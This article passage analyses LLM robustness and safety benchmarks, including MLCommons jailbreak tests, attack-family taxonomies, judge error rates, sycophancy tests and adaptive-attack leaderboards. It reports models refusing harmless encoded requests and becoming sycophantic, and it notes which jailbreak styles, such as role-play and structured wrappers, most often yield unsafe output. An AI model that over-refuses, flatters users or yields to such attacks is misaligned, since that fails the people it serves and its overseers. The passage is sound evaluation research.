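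The researchers read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the edited task but had succeeded on the clean one. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first mistake was to accept a corrupted value and carry it forward. Only ten of the 30 came from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell 41 points over 300 runs. That drop is equivalent to losing full credit on about 123 tasks, so these ten runs account for little of it.

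### EMBERS

*EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is a tool for testing deep research systems, which are agents that split a question into smaller ones, search the web repeatedly and combine what they find. To decide what to edit, the researchers read 384 failed runs from three such systems and looked in each for the earliest mistake that the system never corrected.

| Stage of the earliest uncorrected mistake | Runs | Share |
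|---|---|---|
| Forming the smaller questions | 252 | 65.6% |
| Searching online | 93 | 24.2% |
| Final reasoning | 39 | 10.2% |

In one case, a system trying to find out when a film's story is set shortened "story setting time" to "story time", which could lead to the release date instead. The researchers acknowledge that these attributions are observational. A run with a bad question might have failed later anyway. To establish the cause, a tester could correct the question, continue the run from that point and see whether it succeeds. This is similar to supplying the restored text when testing a single prompt.

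The tool has nine edit rules, five for the user's question and four for an intermediate query. One of the query rules turns keywords into casual speech, for example changing "Peacemaker TV series filming location" to "Where did they shoot the Peacemaker show?" When it edits a query, the tool keeps all the earlier steps, replaces the query and lets the system continue, so testers can examine one stage without changing the ones before it.

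Li and colleagues combined two research systems, two models and four sets of questions into 16 settings, and ran each for 24 hours. They started only from questions that the system had answered correctly three times in a row. The tool EMBERS found 8,340 edited inputs that led to a wrong answer, 3.21 times as many as the better of two other tools. But it also ran 3.11 times as many inputs as that tool, so the share of inputs that led to a wrong answer was almost the same for both.

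Some of the 8,340 are false alarms. In a sample of 384 edited inputs, human evaluators found that 93.5% kept the original intent and 88.8% kept all the information needed for the answer. They agreed with 88.0% of the automatic marks. The rule that makes context less explicit had the highest failure rate, 66%, but it can also easily remove a necessary detail. One edit replaced the year and scores in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague descriptions, which left too little information to identify the countries.

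Three correct runs are a better baseline than one, but they don't guarantee that a fourth will be correct. A system that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three runs, and would still fail one unedited run in five after that. If the chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, 20% of the questions that passed three runs would fail the next one without any edits, which is close to the 21% failure rate for the rule that adds unrelated words. The true rate without edits may well be lower, but Li and colleagues ran each edited input only once and did not run the unedited questions a fourth time for comparison.

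Keeping the earlier steps could supply that control with little extra computation. A tester can save a run up to the chosen query, continue it several times with the original query and several times with the edited one, and compare the success rates. Since all the continuations share the same beginning, earlier random differences can't affect the comparison. Web pages and search rankings can change between continuations, so the tester should also save the search results and reuse them whenever the same query comes up.

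## The same method in safety tests

Testers can also use paired prompts to measure safety. The original prompt is a plainly worded harmful request, and the transformed copy asks for the same thing in another form. The score is the share of responses that are safe, so a refusal counts as a success, although it would count as a failure on a mathematics problem.

This makes a higher score hard to interpret. The model may have recognized the harmful request despite the edit, but it may also refuse anything that looks odd, or it may have failed to understand the text and given an irrelevant reply. Claude's refusals of harmless encoded mathematics would all have counted as safe responses here. Applying the same edit to harmless requests helps separate these cases.

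| Effect of the edit | Safe responses to harmful requests | Useful answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the model's safeguards | Fewer | About the same |
| Makes the model refuse more | More | Fewer, because of refusals |
| Makes the text unintelligible | More | Fewer, because of confused replies |

Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its about 1,000 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. For each model, its ranking lists both a score for harmful content and how often the model refuses the harmless prompts.

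### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, an association of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 requests in 12 hazard categories from MLCommons's existing safety benchmark. They ran each request in its plain form and again under each of a set of known attacks, and a judge model marked every response safe or unsafe. Their main measure is

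Resilience Gap = safe share on plain requests − safe share on attacked requests.

This is the delta with its sign reversed, so a positive gap means that the model became less safe.

The test covered 39 text models, all with public weights. The average safe share fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a relative drop of about 25%. The 19.81% reduction that MLCommons reports is in percentage points. Every model's score fell, and 35 models dropped in grade, 29 by one level and six by two.

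The grades only roughly reflect the size of the gap, because they depend on how a model's unsafe share compares with that of a reference model. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference, "Fair" means 1.5 to 3 times, and "Poor" means anything above that. If the reference is 15%, a model whose unsafe share rises from 20% to 25% drops from Good to Fair, while one whose share rises from 23% to 44% stays at Fair.

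The average also hides large differences between attacks. All but one of the attacks lowered the safe share by more than 30 points on at least one model, and all but one raised it on at least one model. (The paper's text has the second result backwards, but the positive values in its chart make the direction clear.)

### How the judge's errors change the gap

Goel and colleagues checked the judge against 921 human-labeled items and reported a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. They don't say what these are percentages of, but the judge must have passed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and flagged 29.7% of the safe ones, because the other readings contradict their results for other candidate judges. One candidate had a false-safe rate of 84.8% and another a false-unsafe rate of 75.9%. If these were shares of all responses, at least 84.8% of the same items would have to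 be unsafe and at least 75.9% safe, which is impossible. Treating them as shares of each verdict leads to a similar contradiction.

If these rates are the same for plain and attacked requests, and s is the true safe share, then

measured safe share = 0.703s + 0.171(1 − s) = 0.171 + 0.532s.

A true fall from 90% to 70% would appear as a fall from 65.0% to 54.3%, so a 20-point gap would shrink to about 10.6 points. By the same formula, the published gap of 19.81 points would correspond to a true gap of about 37 points.

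That correction would be wrong, because the error rates must have differed between the two conditions. Even if every response were safe, the formula would give a share judged safe of only 70.3%, below the published baseline of 79.89%. The judge must have flagged no more than about 20% of the safe responses to plain requests. Goel and colleagues measured the error rates only on attacked versions of their items, where responses may be harder to judge.

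Different error rates can create a gap or hide one. The table shows three invented cases. Values are percentages, and arrows go from plain to attacked requests.

| Case | True safe share | False-unsafe rate | False-safe rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors in both conditions | 90 → 70 | 29.7 → 29.7 | 17.1 → 17.1 | 10.6 points |
| More false alarms under attack | 90 → 90 | 12 → 29.7 | 17.1 → 17.1 | 15.9 points |
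| More missed harm under attack | 90 → 70 | 12 → 12 | 17.1 → 50 | 4.3 points |

In the second case the attacks have no effect, yet the gap is larger than in the first. The third case could happen if an attack makes the model give an encoded reply and the judge fails to decode it.

If the reported error rates apply only to the attacked requests, about 81% of the responses to those requests were actually safe. The true baseline can't exceed 100%, so the true gap would be at most about 19 points. It could be close to zero if the judge made almost no mistakes on plain requests. These estimates assume that the 921 items are typical of the 39 models' responses, which may not be true. Human labels for a few hundred responses to plain requests would narrow the range considerably.

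### Sorting attacks by mechanism

A gap can also change because the mix of attacks changes. Suppose a model responds safely to 50% of role-play prompts and 90% of prompts with typos. It would respond safely to 58% of the prompts in a test with 80 role-play prompts and 20 typo prompts, and to 82% if those numbers were reversed. Someone comparing the two results could easily conclude that the model had improved.

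*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) proposes sorting attacks into four families by how they work, instead of collecting well-known tricks under loose labels.

| Family | What it does to the request |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes characters or wording but keeps the meaning |
| Encoding abuse | Represents the text differently or puts it in a structured wrapper |
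| Overt carriers | Adds an open instruction to ignore the rules, or a role or template |
| Composition and ordering | Uses misleading context, or splits and rearranges the request |

The families divide into narrower categories. The researchers sorted published attacks into a draft of the scheme and revised it until each attack fit exactly one category. A benchmark can then include attacks from every family and report results for each family separately. The perturbation family includes the same kinds of typos and paraphrases that testers use to measure accuracy.

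Giving each attack a single category makes the counts clear, but an attack may combine several mechanisms. A role-play prompt that also contains encoded text is counted under whichever mechanism seems dominant, although the other may have contributed to the result.

The paper also calls for every request to be run in its original form, and for attack-generating code that others can audit, with deterministic transformations and recorded settings. It gives no model scores because the researchers hadn't yet analyzed the judge's accuracy for each type of attack. MLCommons warns that an overall accuracy figure can hide attacks on which a judge consistently fails.

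### The October 2026 release

Version 1.0 of the benchmark followed in October. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight named models with public weights on 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, and reports results for 11 attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. That gap of 7.57 points is much smaller than the 19.81 points in version 0.5, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed, so the difference isn't evidence that models have become safer.

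The three smaller models averaged a gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models recognized the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or that the judge failed to understand the responses. Running the same attacks on harmless requests would help distinguish the first two explanations.

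Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and structured wrappers 32.8%, compared with 11.08% for plain requests. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and both kinds of perturbation produced them only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Edits that changed only the surface of a request therefore had little effect on average, though some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests.

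The choice of requests probably increased the gap. The researchers ran about 12,000 candidate requests through 12 models and kept those for which the judge marked at least two responses unsafe. Among these, they favored requests that most models had handled safely, which left more room for safety to fall than to rise. They also chose the attack settings that worked best on three trial models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, is also one of the three smaller models in the results, so its gap may be too large, as the researchers acknowledge.

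The baseline for each hazard comes from only 192 plain responses (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% baseline for violent crimes corresponds to three unsafe responses. One or two misjudged baseline responses could not explain the 15-point increase under attack, but it could be inflated if the judge wrongly flagged many more responses under attack.

The new judge had a false-safe rate of 16.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 37.9%, and this time the paper defines both as shares of the true class. If these rates applied equally to both conditions, a true gap of 20 percentage points would be measured as about 9.1 points. But as in version 0.5, the rates can't hold for the whole test, because both published unsafe shares are far below 37.9%. The error rates come from 859 responses to attacks on only 15 requests, and one person labeled most of them. Those responses may have been harder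 to judge than those in the benchmark. The researchers don't give separate error rates for each attack family, which the February paper had listed as a requirement for this release.

MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training against them. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild the test from the published description, so checking it independently requires access to MLCommons's private records.

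### Prompt variation in misalignment tests

Safety tests also measure tendencies such as dishonesty, using prompts that may contain nothing harmful. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team examined how much prompt wording affects such tests. They tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite each prompt in 26 ways, including changes to formatting, tone and framing.

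The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each rewrite four times. The effects varied across tests and models. More capable models weren't generally steadier, and changes in tone or framing didn't generally have larger effects than changes in formatting. On the sycophancy test, almost all the models' behavior changed more after a rewrite than between runs of the same prompt. The evidence for this was weaker on the other two tests.

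The most consistent result was that presenting a situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. The study tested many combinations of edit and test, so this result could be due to chance. A hypothetical question may also deserve a different answer from a real one. The study used only seven original prompts, two or three per test, and many scores were already near the minimum or maximum. Its results are a good reason to try several wordings before reporting a misalignment score, but they don't reliably predict how much the score will change.

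### Testing what developers say about their models

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's behavior and test results. In October, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) introduced LEST, a method that uses transformed prompts to look for counterexamples to the claims in system cards.

The researchers found 56 safety claims in selected sections of the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Outsiders could test 29 of them by prompting the model. Most of the rest concerned internal behavior or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. They then matched the claims with 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. These requests covered only 17 of the 29 testable claims.

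For nine of the covered claims, a change from refusal to compliance would count as evidence against the claim. The test doesn't work if, for example, a card states that a model occasionally complies with harmful requests, because an instance of compliance supports that claim.

The two models refused 94 and 93 of the 97 original requests. The researchers then made 1,836 transformed copies, using edits such as substituting synonyms, paraphrasing and replacing one social group with another. Three automatic judges voted on each response, and three people checked every apparent change from refusal to compliance.

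| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The automatic judges reported a change from refusal to compliance | 312 |
| People agreed that the edit had kept the harmful intent | 88 |
| People also agreed that the model had complied | 19 |

Only 6% of the apparent failures were therefore real. The edits had passed automatic checks for grammar and similarity, and in a sample of 150, people found that 89.3% had kept the harmful intent. Among the 312 apparent failures, only 28.2% had. A model should answer a request that an edit has accidentally made harmless, so faulty edits are more common among the apparent failures than among the edits as a whole. Checking a sample of all the edits therefore can't replace checking the apparent failures.

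The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims. They came from about 3,400 tests in which the model had refused the original request, a rate of roughly 0.6%. One counterexample refutes a claim that a model never does something, but not a claim that it usually refuses.

Even a confirmed case can be debatable. In one of the paper's examples, the user originally asks for slurs to use against one ethnic group. In the edited copy, the user asks what slurs "will be used" against another, which could be a request for information. The researchers treat the response as a counterexample to a claim that Claude doesn't produce unfair or stereotyped outputs, although that claim appears in the card's discussion of a particular bias test.

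Moshood and colleagues reran the prompts behind the 312 apparent failures four times each, and the judges again marked about 80% of the responses as compliant. But they don't report rerunning the original requests, so some of the original refusals may have been due to chance. For the three claims without a counterexample, they report only that they observed none. That caution is right, especially since people checked only the cases the automatic judges had flagged, and the judges may have missed others.

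### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

These tests use transformations that are fixed before the scored run, but an attacker can read each refusal, change the request and try again, and needs only one success. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would score 99% for safety on a benchmark, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from the replies may need far fewer attempts.

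In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 expert-guided ones per model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). An attack counted as a success if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. On Grok 4.5, 63 random attacks and 385 expert-guided attacks succeeded, or about 6% and 77% if each attack counts once. A test that used only the random attacks would have greatly underestimated what an expert could do.

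Neither search succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. No successes in 1,000 random attacks means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn the same way would work. This limit does not apply to attacks drawn in other ways, including new techniques and attacks adapted to the model's replies.

The leaderboard in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable attack. This is closer to what a defender needs to know than an average score, but a better search method could lower the cost. Attacks that develop over a conversation can also change the ranking. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that some of the 15 closed models Cisco tested did much worse in conversations than on single prompts, while others did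 better.

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing versions of a model. If a new version fails on attacks that the old one reliably resisted, its developer has found a loss of safety, regardless of which other attacks might work.
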